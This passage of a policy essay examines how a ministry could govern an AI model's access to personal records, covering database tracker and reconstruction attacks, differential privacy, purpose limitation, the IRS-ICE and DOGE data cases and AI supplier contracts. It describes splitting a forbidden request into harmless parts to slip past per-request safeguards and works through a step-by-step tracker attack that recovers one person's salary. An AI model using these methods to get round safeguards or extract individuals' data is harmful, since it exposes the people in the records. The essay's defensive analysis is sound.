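Higher tiers require evidence that is harder to produce. An individual who wants Defense access shows a passport or similar document and describes the work. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs something like a professional accreditation, or public credit for having found a flaw. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and "any request with stated malicious intent", though this last rule won't catch attackers who hide their intent.

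OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It gave vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). It also runs a programme for life-science institutions that considers the intended use.

These programmes consider both the subject of a question and who is asking it, and they are fairly good evidence that a company can run such a system on a large scale. Anthropic approves an organisation from outside, and the organisation's own administrator then chooses which employees get access. A ministry that runs its own model has an administrator but lacks the outside approval, which is an important part of the system.

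### Permitted answers that reveal a forbidden one

Wybitul warns that a user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, so a rule applied to each part separately will allow them all. Databases have the same weakness. In an *inference attack*, a user combines the answers to several permitted queries to learn something that no single query is allowed to reveal. The problem is defined precisely enough in databases for mathematicians to prove which defences work.

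Suppose a department of the ministry employs 100 people, and its payroll system reports pay only as totals for groups of 5 to 95 people. The lower limit stops anyone from asking for one person's pay directly, and the upper limit stops them from working it out by asking for the total of the other 99 and subtracting that from the total for everyone.

The department has 20 engineers, of whom 19 are men. An official asks for the engineers' total salary and learns that it is 1,640,000 euros. He then asks for the men's total, which is 1,558,000 euros. Both groups are well within the limits. The difference, 82,000 euros, is the salary of the only woman.

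Refusing that particular pair of questions would not help much. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) describes a method that works on almost any database of this type and needs no such pair. Suppose the database has *n* records and the system answers questions only about groups of *k* to *n* − *k* records. A *general tracker* is any description *T* that fits between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records. In the department, any description that fits 10 to 90 people will do, such as "joined before 2020", which fits 45.

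Write *q*(X) for the total over a group X, and let *C* be a group too small for the system to discuss. The asker first finds the total for everyone:

*Q* = *q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*)

He then asks two more questions and computes:

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*

Everyone outside *C* belongs to exactly one of the two groups in this formula, while the members of *C* belong to both. Subtracting *Q* removes each person once and leaves only *C*. If the forbidden group is too large, the asker applies the method to everyone outside it and subtracts the result from *Q*.

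Suppose the department's 45 earlier recruits earn a total of 3,100,000 euros and the other 55 earn 3,900,000, so *Q* is 7,000,000. The woman engineer joined in 2022, so she is in the second group. Adding her to the first group makes 46 people, who earn 3,182,000. Adding her to the second changes nothing. The two totals add up to 7,082,000, and subtracting *Q* leaves her salary, 82,000. The official never had to ask about engineers' pay directly, and the same tracker works for all her colleagues.

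The tracker method also works for any column of figures. Denning and colleagues illustrate this with records of 12 members of an invented university college, which include their political donations. Using a variant with two trackers, they work out that a professor called Dodd gave 50 dollars.

Raising the minimum group size, *k*, is a poor remedy. General trackers can exist until *k* exceeds a quarter of the records, and the variant with two trackers works up to a third. To rule out both, the department's system would have to refuse every group smaller than 34 or larger than 66. That would make it nearly useless for statistics, and attacks on particular people would often still succeed.

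Trackers are also easy to find. One always exists if *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes, which for the department means 11 different job titles. Denning and colleagues note the irony that a database of more varied people is both more useful to statisticians and more likely to have a tracker. They conclude that no system can keep every individual's data completely secret and also give exact totals for any group a user describes.

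### What a refusal gives away

An obvious fix is an auditing program that checks each new question against everything the official has asked before, and refuses if the answers together would reveal somebody's data. It would have stopped him when he asked about the male engineers.

The program would have to treat people who might share answers as a single person. If one official asks about all the engineers and a colleague asks about the men, neither person's history looks suspicious on its own.

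A less obvious problem is that a refusal can itself reveal information, as Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). In a version of their example adapted to the ministry, three police officers each have disciplinary points, and the auditing program refuses a question only when the true answer would reveal one officer's number. An official asks for the sum and learns that it is 15. He then asks for the highest of the three numbers, and the program refuses. If he knows the program's rule, he can infer that each officer has 5 points, because 5 is the only answer that would have revealed an officer's number.

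The refusal lets him work out all three numbers, just as the answer would have. The highest number can't be below 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it were above 5, the answer would not have revealed how many points each officer had, so the program would have given it. The highest must therefore be exactly 5, which means every officer has 5.

Their solution is to make the program decide without looking at the true answer. It considers only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, and refuses if the new answer would be revealing under *any* data consistent with those earlier answers. They call such an auditor *simulatable* because the official could run the same test himself and predict the refusal, so he learns nothing from the refusal. However, this auditor refuses more often. It would refuse the question about the highest number even if the officers had 9,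 4 and 2 points, when a true answer would have exposed nobody.

### How much error is enough

A database can also protect people by adding a small random error to every answer. If it did this to each payroll total, the official's subtraction would give him the woman's salary distorted by the errors in both totals.

In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors in a database's answers have to be to protect privacy. In their model, each record holds a single yes or no, such as whether an officer has ever had a complaint upheld. The attacker names any group and learns roughly how many of its members have a yes. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of records, an attacker with an ordinary computer can reconstruct almost the entire database. The number of questions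 he needs grows a little faster than the number of records.

Suppose a police force has 10,000 officers, the square root of which is 100, and every answer is within 5 of the truth. The attacker asks about many random groups, each containing about half the force, and has a program search for a list of yeses and noes, one per officer, that fits all the answers to within 5. A list that is wrong about 1,000 officers would typically miss the true count for a random half of the force by about 16 or more, because the mistakes cancel only partly. But a list that fits an answer to within 5 can be at most 10 away from the true count, so a few random questions would probably rule out the bad list. After enough questions, the only lists that still fit are right about nearly everybody.

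In this example, the errors would have to approach 100, or 1 per cent of the force, to protect against an attacker who can ask that many questions. Errors that large are tolerable in figures for the whole force, but they would make the figures for a police station with 40 officers useless. Much smaller errors are enough if the attacker can ask only a few questions, so the protection depends on the number of questions as well as the noise.

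### Differential privacy and its budget

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced *differential privacy*, which turns this dependence into a rule. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* considers it in a setting where privacy remains hard to protect even after an institution has solved the usual problems of who gets access to data and for what purpose.

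The definition compares two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. A method of answering is differentially private, with a privacy loss of ε (epsilon), if no result is more than *e*^ε times as likely under one version as under the other, where *e* is about 2.718. When ε is small, the answers look much the same whatever that person's record contains, so they reveal little about it.

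An attacker's suspicion gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose he knows everybody else's record and thinks it equally likely that an officer has a complaint on file or doesn't. After seeing the answers, he can be at most this sure:

| Total ε | Factor *e*^ε | 50 per cent suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62 per cent |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73 per cent |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3 per cent |

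Privacy losses add up. Two answers with an ε of 0.5 each have a combined loss of at most 1, even if the asker chose the second question after seeing the first answer. (More refined accounting gives a lower total for a long series of answers.) An institution can therefore set a *privacy budget* for a database, subtract each answer's loss from it and stop answering when it runs out. The institution doesn't have to recognise a tracker or guess the asker's intentions.

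For a simple count, a standard method adds random noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of about 1.4 divided by ε. Suppose the department has a budget of 1. It can answer two questions about how many of its 100 people are on sick leave, with noise of about 3 in each answer. If it answers 20 questions instead, the noise rises to about 28 in each, which makes the answers useless. For a ministry with 50,000 staff, noise of 28 would hardly matter.

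Totals need more noise, because the noise has to hide the largest salary anyone could have. If the system treats pay above 150,000 euros as 150,000 and uses a privacy budget of 0.5 for each total, the noise is about 424,000 euros. When the official subtracts the two totals for the engineers, the errors combine to about 600,000 and hide the 82,000-euro salary he wants to find. The noise also makes the engineers' total almost useless, but on a ministry's payroll of 3.5 billion it is only about a hundredth of one per cent.

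Somebody still has to decide whether to set a budget for each user or a single budget for the whole database. With a budget for each user, ten colleagues can pool their answers and reach ten times the loss allowed for one user. A single budget prevents that, but the first busy analyst may use it up, and then nobody can ask anything more about those records.

### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

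The US Census Bureau, which must by law keep individual answers confidential, carried out the largest test of reconstruction. For the 2010 census, it had protected people mainly by swapping some households' records between areas before compiling its statistics. It then published billions of figures, many about single blocks with a handful of residents.

An invented block with three residents shows how such tables can be combined. One table lists a man of 50 and women of 34 and 61. Another shows that two residents are white and one is Black, and that the Black resident is a woman. A third gives the Black resident's age group as over 60. Only by combining the tables can a reader tell that the woman of 61 is Black. The Bureau had computers solve the same kind of puzzle for every block in the country, to recover each resident's sex, age, race and ethnicity.

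John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, reported the results in a 2021 court declaration. The reconstructed records matched the confidential ones exactly for 46 per cent of the population, and for 71 per cent when allowing ages to differ by one year. The Bureau then linked the reconstructed records to commercial data containing names and addresses, and confirmed that it had correctly identified 52 million people, about 17 per cent of the population.

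Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the experiment was like a clinical trial without a control group. In a block with many people, a randomly invented 34-year-old woman will often match a real resident, and in a block where nearly everyone is white, guessing "white" is nearly always right. They simulated such guesses and concluded that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches.

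Abowd and colleagues responded in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), showing that for 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy for 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was unusual for their block. Guessing the block's most common answer would always be wrong for these people.

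This reply largely answers the objection about chance, but it reduces the count from 52 million people to 3.4 million. The 52 million included many people about whom an attacker could have guessed most of what he learned. The 3.4 million stand out, so they are the people a confidentiality rule most needs to protect. Reconstruction can't measure how much harm it does when somebody learns a neighbour's ethnicity.

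For the 2020 census the Bureau switched to differential privacy. A trial release in April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2. After users complained about accuracy, the Bureau raised this to 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. The formal guarantee is then very weak, since *e*^19.61 is more than 300 million. But it describes the worst case across the whole release, and Abowd and colleagues found that the new method did defend against reconstruction in practice. Differential privacy lets an institution measure how much privacy is lost, but the people who want accurate figures and the people in the records still have to argue over how much loss to accept.

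### What carries over to free-form questions

Some of this theory applies directly to a model. If the ministry wants its model to answer statistical questions about staff, it can keep the personnel files behind a query program that adds noise and tracks the privacy budget, and give the model only the noisy totals. No computation on those totals can increase the privacy loss unless it also uses the files. This is true however capable the model is, so the ministry doesn't have to trust it.

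If the model can request exact totals instead, inference attacks become easier. The official can ask how the woman engineer's pay compares with her colleagues' without knowing what a tracker is, and the model may do the subtraction for him.

An institution also needs to look at a person's questions to an AI model together. By default, Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It exempts some customers. A 30-day record could also miss someone who spreads their questions over a year.

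A refusal from a model can reveal information, much as a refusal from a database can. The classifiers on Fable read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a file can trigger a block even if the user's request is harmless. In the ministry, an official who asked for a summary of an officer's file and was refused would learn that the file contained something sensitive. It would be safer to decide based on the question and the asker before the model opens the file, although the system would then also refuse requests about officers whose files contain nothing sensitive. Anthropic takes a different precaution against probing, charging for some refused requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

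The counting does not apply to free-form answers, because *n*, *k* and ε all assume a fixed set of records, each belonging to one person. Such an answer may draw on a tax file, a company register, a news report and whatever the model learned in training. The debt of the husband's firm might count as his record, the firm's or the legislator's. Until someone decides whose record it is, nobody can calculate how far one person's data could change the answer, or how much noise would hide that change. Random noise also suits totals better than paragraphs, where it would produce false statements about people.

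Many legitimate questions are about one person. For example, a tax investigator who asks what a suspect owes needs the exact figure, which differential privacy is designed to hide.

A privacy budget does not limit advice that uses no confidential records. An answer about postponing an election that rests only on published law has a privacy loss (ε) of zero, so the model could give a hundred such answers without using any of the budget.

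## Limiting questions to a stated purpose

A privacy budget does not depend on what the asker will do with the answer. Purpose limitation forbids staff to ask for any reason other than the stated one, even if they have clearance and the answer reveals little. It can therefore cover the question about postponing the election. The ministry might allow questions about emergency powers when officials are preparing for floods, but forbid the same questions when the aim is to help the party in office.

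### What the rule requires

The best-known version is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and must not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. In a press release, *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), the EU's privacy regulators, then known collectively as the Article 29 Working Party, justified the principle on the grounds that people who hand over their data usually have expectations about its use, and that an organisation keeps their trust by honouring those expectations.

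The purpose rule differs from *need-to-know*, which lets an employee see a record only if her job requires it. A tax inspector assessing a legislator's return needs to know what she owes, so he may open the file. But if he then passes the figure to a friend in the minister's office, he breaks the purpose rule.

Consent also differs from purpose limitation, because it depends on the person in the records. The legislator never agreed to give the ministry her tax return, which the law required her to file, but purpose limitation still protects her. Under the GDPR, a person can loosen that limit by consenting to a new use of her data.

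The GDPR does not forbid every new use. Article 6(4) lists what an organisation must consider when it decides whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could do to those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

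Suppose the minister's chief of staff wants to search tax files for legislators with hidden debts. The search fails on almost every count: finding legislators who are open to pressure has no link to collecting tax, the legislators had no choice about filing, the search could ruin them, and the chief of staff offers no safeguards. A search of the same files for tax evasion would pass easily, because it serves the purpose for which the tax office collected them.

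Passing the compatibility test doesn't by itself make a new use lawful. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains that the article only tests compatibility and provides no independent legal basis for the new use.

PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility*, a guide for researchers, explains that reusing data for research or statistics counts as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation has suitable safeguards. A law can also authorise an incompatible use if it is a necessary and proportionate way to protect something like public security. Stevens & Bolton's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party opinion* reports that the regulators objected that an early draft of the GDPR would have let an organisation make any incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal ground for it. The final text dropped that provision.

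Much of an interior ministry's work falls outside the GDPR. A separate EU directive covers police work on crime, with a similar but looser rule. Neither law covers national security.

### Why "security" limits very little

The compatibility test compares a new use with the original purpose, so a vague original purpose makes the test easy to pass. Suppose the ministry states that its model is for "security". Every use except the grant summaries would then be easy to fit in. Repairing the voter register could count as network security, and looking for a legislator with hidden debts could count as a security check because she is open to blackmail. An officer who might refuse orders could be called an insider risk, and a government could say it was postponing an election to protect public order.

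WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013) summarises EU regulators' advice to avoid generic descriptions such as "IT-security" and to break general purposes into "sub-purposes". For the voter register, the ministry could state the purpose as "find and repair flaws in the register's software before the spring election, using the software inventory". A reviewer can compare a question with that purpose. A question about which voters had recently changed address, for example, would plainly fall outside it.

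One way to check a stated purpose is to try to name a question that the same department might want to ask but the purpose would exclude. "Security" and "improving public services" both fail this check.

Narrow purposes make investigation harder, because investigators often don't know what they are looking for. An analyst repairing the register might find signs that someone had already changed entries in it, and would need permission for a new purpose before she could find out who. The ministry would need a quick way to grant that permission, or staff would soon go back to stating broad purposes.

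Purpose limits are also harder to enforce when a model is trained on the records. A database can label each record with the purpose for which officials collected it and block requests made for any other purpose. If the ministry fine-tunes its model on tax files, the model may use what it learned from them in an answer about police postings. It is safer to keep the files out of the training data and let the model open them only for questions with a matching purpose.

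### The strictest working model

Statistical agencies apply the rule more strictly than almost any other public body. Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau, forbids staff to use census answers for anything except statistics. Only people who have sworn an oath may see an individual's answers, and anyone who wrongly discloses them can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 sets a similar rule for data that people give federal agencies under a promise that it will be kept confidential and used only for statistics.

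The 2018 law defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying their members. This excludes any use of identifiable data that affects a particular person's rights, privileges or benefits, such as law enforcement or regulation.

This definition avoids the problem with "security". The reviewer can check whether what the asker wants to produce concerns a group or a person, without guessing the asker's motive or deciding how important the work is. The ministry's questions about legislators and police officers would both fail, and so would a well-meaning investigator's question about a single suspect.

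The agencies still let outsiders work with individual records, because researchers can't answer every question from the published tables. Suppose an economist using the American system wants to know whether factories that lose a big customer lay off their older workers first.

1. **Application.** She applies through a website that the federal statistical agencies share. She lists the files she wants, explains why public data won't do and describes the tables she hopes to publish.
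2. **Project approval.** The Census Bureau checks that the purpose is statistical. Title 13 also requires her project to benefit the Bureau's own work, so she offers to report errors in its records of factory closures. Because some of the files contain tax data, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reviews the project too. All this can take months.
3. **Oath.** After a background check, she swears to keep the data confidential for life. She now faces the same penalties as the Bureau's staff.
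4. **Secure room.** She works in one of about 30 research centres, mostly at universities and regional branches of the central bank. Her terminal shows her data held on the Bureau's computers. It opens only the files in her application, with codes in place of workers' names.
5. **Analysis.** She can run any calculation that serves the approved project, without asking permission each time.
6. **Output check.** She asks to take out a table of layoffs by county. One county has only two factories, and the owner of either could subtract his own layoffs to learn his rival's. The reviewer makes her merge that county with its neighbours and round the counts.
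7. **Release.** The Bureau sends her the revised table, which is the only thing that leaves the room.

The Bureau approved a project and then checked its output, but did not approve each of the hundreds of calculations in between. A ministry could do the same for its model. A supervisor could approve the repair of the voter register once, with a list of records and an end date, and the analyst could then ask as many questions as the work required. This would interrupt her far less than having each question approved, but it would leave her some room to ask about other things under the same approval.

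### The Five Safes

Britain's statistical office developed a checklist for such arrangements in the early 2000s, when Felix Ritchie worked there. Data services in several countries now use it under the name *Five Safes*. The right-hand column applies it to the ministry:

| Test | What a research service asks | What the ministry could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Which case or task needs this answer? |
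| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Does the asker have the training, and no personal stake in the answer? |
| Safe settings | Does the room or computer system prevent misuse? | Can the asker copy records or switch off the log? |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify a person? | Does the model open only the records the task needs? |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Who checks the answer before it goes further? |

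The tests work together, so a service can give very detailed data to trusted researchers in a locked room but give the public only data with almost everything identifying removed. Purpose limitation falls mainly under the first test, and the others make it harder for someone who lied about their purpose to benefit.

The fifth test is the hardest to transfer because a statistical agency can refuse to release anything about an identifiable person, but a tax investigator needs an answer about a named suspect. The ministry could split its system in two. Staff with statistical questions would get answers about groups, which would go through the usual output check. Staff with questions about individuals would have to give a case number, which a supervisor could check against the case file. It would then be hard to search legislators' debts without an open investigation, because the person searching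 would have to invent one.

### When the law changes

A change in the law can end even the strictest purpose rule. Before the 1940 census, President Roosevelt assured Americans that the government would not disclose information about individuals. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to any federal agency for use in the war.

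*Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (2007), by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, uses government archives to show how the 1942 Act affected census confidentiality. In August 1943 the Treasury, which then ran the Secret Service, asked for information about people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the Census Bureau supplied the names and addresses of 79 people. The disclosure was lawful under the Act. Congress had changed the law openly, but the public did not learn about this use of it for more than 60 years.

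The Bureau did greater harm with counts that named no one. *After Pearl Harbor* (2000), an earlier paper by Seltzer and Anderson, describes how its staff began tabulating the Japanese American population within days of the attack and later gave the army counts for areas as small as city blocks. The army used such figures to plan the removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast, most of them American citizens.

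Those counts would have met a strict definition of a statistical purpose. The definition protects a person from being singled out, but not a group whose members all face the same treatment. If the ministry's model is allowed to answer any question about groups, an official could ask which districts have the most supporters of a banned party and send police there without knowing anyone's name.

The wartime power expired in 1947, and Title 13 has since restored the limit. Congress could remove it again. An agency can reduce what that would expose by keeping less data or deleting names early.

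### When officials reinterpret the purpose

Officials can also reinterpret a law without changing it. After the Watergate scandal exposed how President Nixon's administration had used tax information against its enemies, Congress barred the IRS from sharing tax records with other agencies except under strict conditions. One exception, for crimes unrelated to tax, lets an agency request certain information if it gives the taxpayer's name and address. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

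In 2025, the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, agreed to use this exception. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE sent a single file with fields for each person's name, taxpayer number and address. For most of the people it identified, an IRS program compared the name and number, but not the address ICE had supplied, with IRS records. If the name and number matched, it disclosed the person's last known address.

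The program required only that the address field contain five or nine digits, like an American postcode. The appeals court noted that "any random five or nine digits" would do, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, about one for every 27 people in the file. It later found that some of ICE's entries had no street name or read "Unknown Address". It estimated that such entries affected fewer than 5 per cent of the disclosures.

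The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the addresses. It argued that someone could be directly engaged in an investigation that began with a broad look at the data. By that argument, almost any search of a large database could count as work on a case. The judge blocked the procedure in November 2025 and wrote that merely relaying information to colleagues did not count as being directly engaged in an investigation.

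Three lawsuits have produced different results because they challenge different things:

| Lawsuit | What it challenges | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos* | The agreement between the agencies | In February 2026 an appeals court in Washington refused to block it |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | The IRS's matching procedure | The same court upheld the block on 8 September 2026 |
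| *Community Economic Development Center* | Use of the addresses by ICE and its parent department | A Massachusetts judge barred it in February 2026; the government's appeal is pending |

The February decision partly supports the government. Judge Edwards (2026) wrote for the court in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that the law probably lets the IRS disclose addresses after a proper request. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress never meant agencies to collect addresses in bulk, but the court found no such limit in the text, so the new reading of the purpose stands for now.

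Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, quoted Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the procedure for sharing taxpayer information "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". When the government complained that the block on sharing hindered criminal investigations, she called that "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

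The Massachusetts case may reopen the larger question. At a hearing on 7 October, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

A purpose check that only confirms that a field is filled in would fail in the same way for an AI model, because software that sends the ministry's model a million queries can attach "criminal investigation" to every one. To catch this, the system would have to compare each stated purpose with something the asker did not write, such as a court's record of the case. Courts eventually stopped the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE, but only after ICE had received them.

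### When new insiders arrive

A stated purpose can also stay the same while the people who claim it change. On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and told it to modernise government technology. Its staff soon asked the Social Security Administration, which holds records on nearly every American, for access to data with names attached. Career officials resisted and then resigned. A new acting head of the agency granted the access, according to the court opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026).

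The Social Security Administration told a court that its DOGE team was there to detect fraud, waste and abuse. Three organisations sued, and Judge Ellen Hollander restricted the team's access to the agency's data in March 2025. An appeals court refused to suspend her later order. In that ruling, Judge Robert King wrote that the team had had more access than "all but the few most experienced and trusted" employees (Bloomberg Government, *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*, 2025). The Supreme Court then suspended the order while the appeal continued.

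In January 2026, the government corrected its earlier statements to the court in *AFSCME v. SSA*, in a notice that the plaintiffs' lawyer forwarded to the appeals judges (Swift, 2026). The government disclosed that a political advocacy group had asked two members of the DOGE team to analyse voter rolls, hoping to find fraud and overturn election results in some states. One of the two, acting as a Social Security employee, signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group.

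He sent the group the signed agreement on 24 March 2025. That morning, four days after the judge restricted access, a member of the team had searched personal records. The team's access ended at about noon, and the agency then told the court that it had revoked that access.

The agency said it had seen no evidence that anyone gave Social Security data to the group. But it found that the team had shared data through an outside company's server, which the agency had not approved, and it could not tell which data were involved. Earlier in March, a team member had copied a senior DOGE adviser on an e-mail with an encrypted file. The agency believed the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people but could not open it to check.

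The notice is strong evidence because the government was admitting facts that hurt its own case. It shows how little the stated purpose restrained the team, though it does not show that the team changed any election records or gave the advocacy group any names. The agency first learned of the agreement in November 2025, about eight months after it was signed, during a review unrelated to the lawsuit. Nobody had sent the agreement to the agency's data-exchange office, which would normally have reviewed it.

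The full appeals court nevertheless lifted Hollander's order in April 2026. The majority considered only the plaintiffs' original argument, that the access itself invaded people's privacy, and held that money or a later order could still remedy that harm. It also pointed out that the suspended order was protecting nobody at the time. In partial dissent, King called the team "rogue actors whose activities are hidden from SSA itself" and said the majority should have used the corrected facts.

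The case continues before Hollander. In April she ordered the government to hand over evidence about whether DOGE had disobeyed her (Law360, *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*). On 26 June she refused to withdraw or suspend that order (Hollander 2026, *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*).

In a parallel case that has gone further, a federal court in New York ruled on 20 October 2026 that the government's personnel office broke the law by giving DOGE millions of employees' records. The court will decide on a remedy later, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group on the plaintiffs' side.

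The ministry would face the same difficulty if a new minister brought in a team and gave its members staff accounts. The team would pass the identity and role checks, and a purpose as broad as "reducing fraud" would cover the tax, police and personnel files. The ministry could require new arrivals to state a purpose for each project, as the economist had to, and give them only the files that project needs. It would also need someone with the authority to refuse access. The officials who tried to do so at Social Security are no longer there.

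### Purpose limits in AI contracts

An institution or a legislature can set the purpose, but a company that supplies an AI model can also set limits in its contract. These contracts typically name a few forbidden uses and allow everything else, whereas the GDPR requires an organisation to name the purposes it will serve.

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon. The two sides later fell out over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

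After talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label stops the military from using Claude, and defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

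Other companies accepted broader terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows use for all lawful purposes and relies largely on existing law and Pentagon policy to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of the filters on its models and planned to involve its own security-cleared staff.

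The Information reported that Google later agreed to let its model be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the model is not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto a lawful government decision.

None of the companies wanted its model used for mass surveillance, and the difference between these contracts and Anthropic's demand matters most when a use is lawful but alarming. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in a February 2026 statement that American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A model could assemble these records into a detailed picture of the life of everyone in the population. A contract that forbids mass surveillance would not allow this, but one that forbids only unlawful surveillance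 might.

### Should a supplier limit an elected government?

The Pentagon's case is about who should decide how the military uses a model. Voters can remove a government, and legislatures and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company having any say over military operations. An officer who relies on a model in a crisis can't wait while a supplier's lawyers decide whether his question breaks the contract.

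A supplier might also choose worse limits than Anthropic did. It could forbid questions about its own taxes, or refuse to help regulators investigate its competitors' complaints. If every supplier set different rules, the government's powers would depend partly on which products it had bought.

Anthropic's case starts from a company's freedom to refuse a sale. A government that dislikes the terms can buy another model, and few people think a company must supply any product for any lawful use. The supplier may also know its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. Amodei's argument that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons is as much an engineering judgement as a political one.

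The tax case supports this side of the argument. Until a court rules, "all lawful purposes" means whatever the government's own lawyers consider lawful. The IRS's lawyers defended its matching procedure, and ICE had more than 47,000 addresses before a court stopped the exchange. A limit in a contract can apply before the first query, without anyone having to discover a violation and sue.

The strongest democratic answer would be for the legislature to decide which questions the government may put to an AI model. Until it does, a supplier's limit seems easiest to defend if it is narrow, public and settled before the sale, so that voters can see it and the government can choose another supplier. Anthropic's two limits were narrow and public, but the dispute arose after the military had started to rely on Claude, which makes the Pentagon's worry about dependence more reasonable. If the California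 judge was right that the motive was retaliation, though, that worry doesn't justify a penalty that also affects contractors.

A supplier's limit may also restrain customers less than either side suggests. The Pentagon could turn to companies with looser terms, and any government can download an open model and use it with no supplier watching. Even a customer who accepts the limit may run the model on a classified network, where the supplier cannot read the questions. The supplier would then have to rely on the customer to report its own violations.

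## Keeping a record of who asked what

A parliament or court that investigates the ministry later depends on the query log for what it can find out, much as a supplier does when it can't read its customer's questions.

### What an entry should hold

Suppose the minister's chief of staff asks the model which legislators have hidden debts, and an auditor opens the log six months later. She has to work out what happened without his help. A useful entry would give her seven things:

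| Item | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Asker | The chief of staff, under his own login | To hold a person responsible |
| Time | 21:40 on the eve of a budget vote | To connect the question with events |
| Exact words | "Which budget committee members have undeclared debts?" | To tell it from a harmless question on the same subject |
| Stated reason | "Anti-corruption", with a case number | To compare it with the case file |
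| Model version | The model, its filters and its system prompt | To see whether he used a version without guardrails |
| Data opened | Twelve tax files and the company register | To know whose records he reached |
| Answer | Three names | To know what he learned |

A log of a model's use has to include its answers, because the model may answer the same question differently each time, and the ministry may have replaced it by the time of an audit. A database log can leave out the results, because an auditor can repeat the search on the same table and get the same rows. The model's log also has to include the whole conversation. If a user asks "Which of them is most worried about re-election?", an auditor needs the earlier question to know who "them" refers to.

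### Making deletions visible

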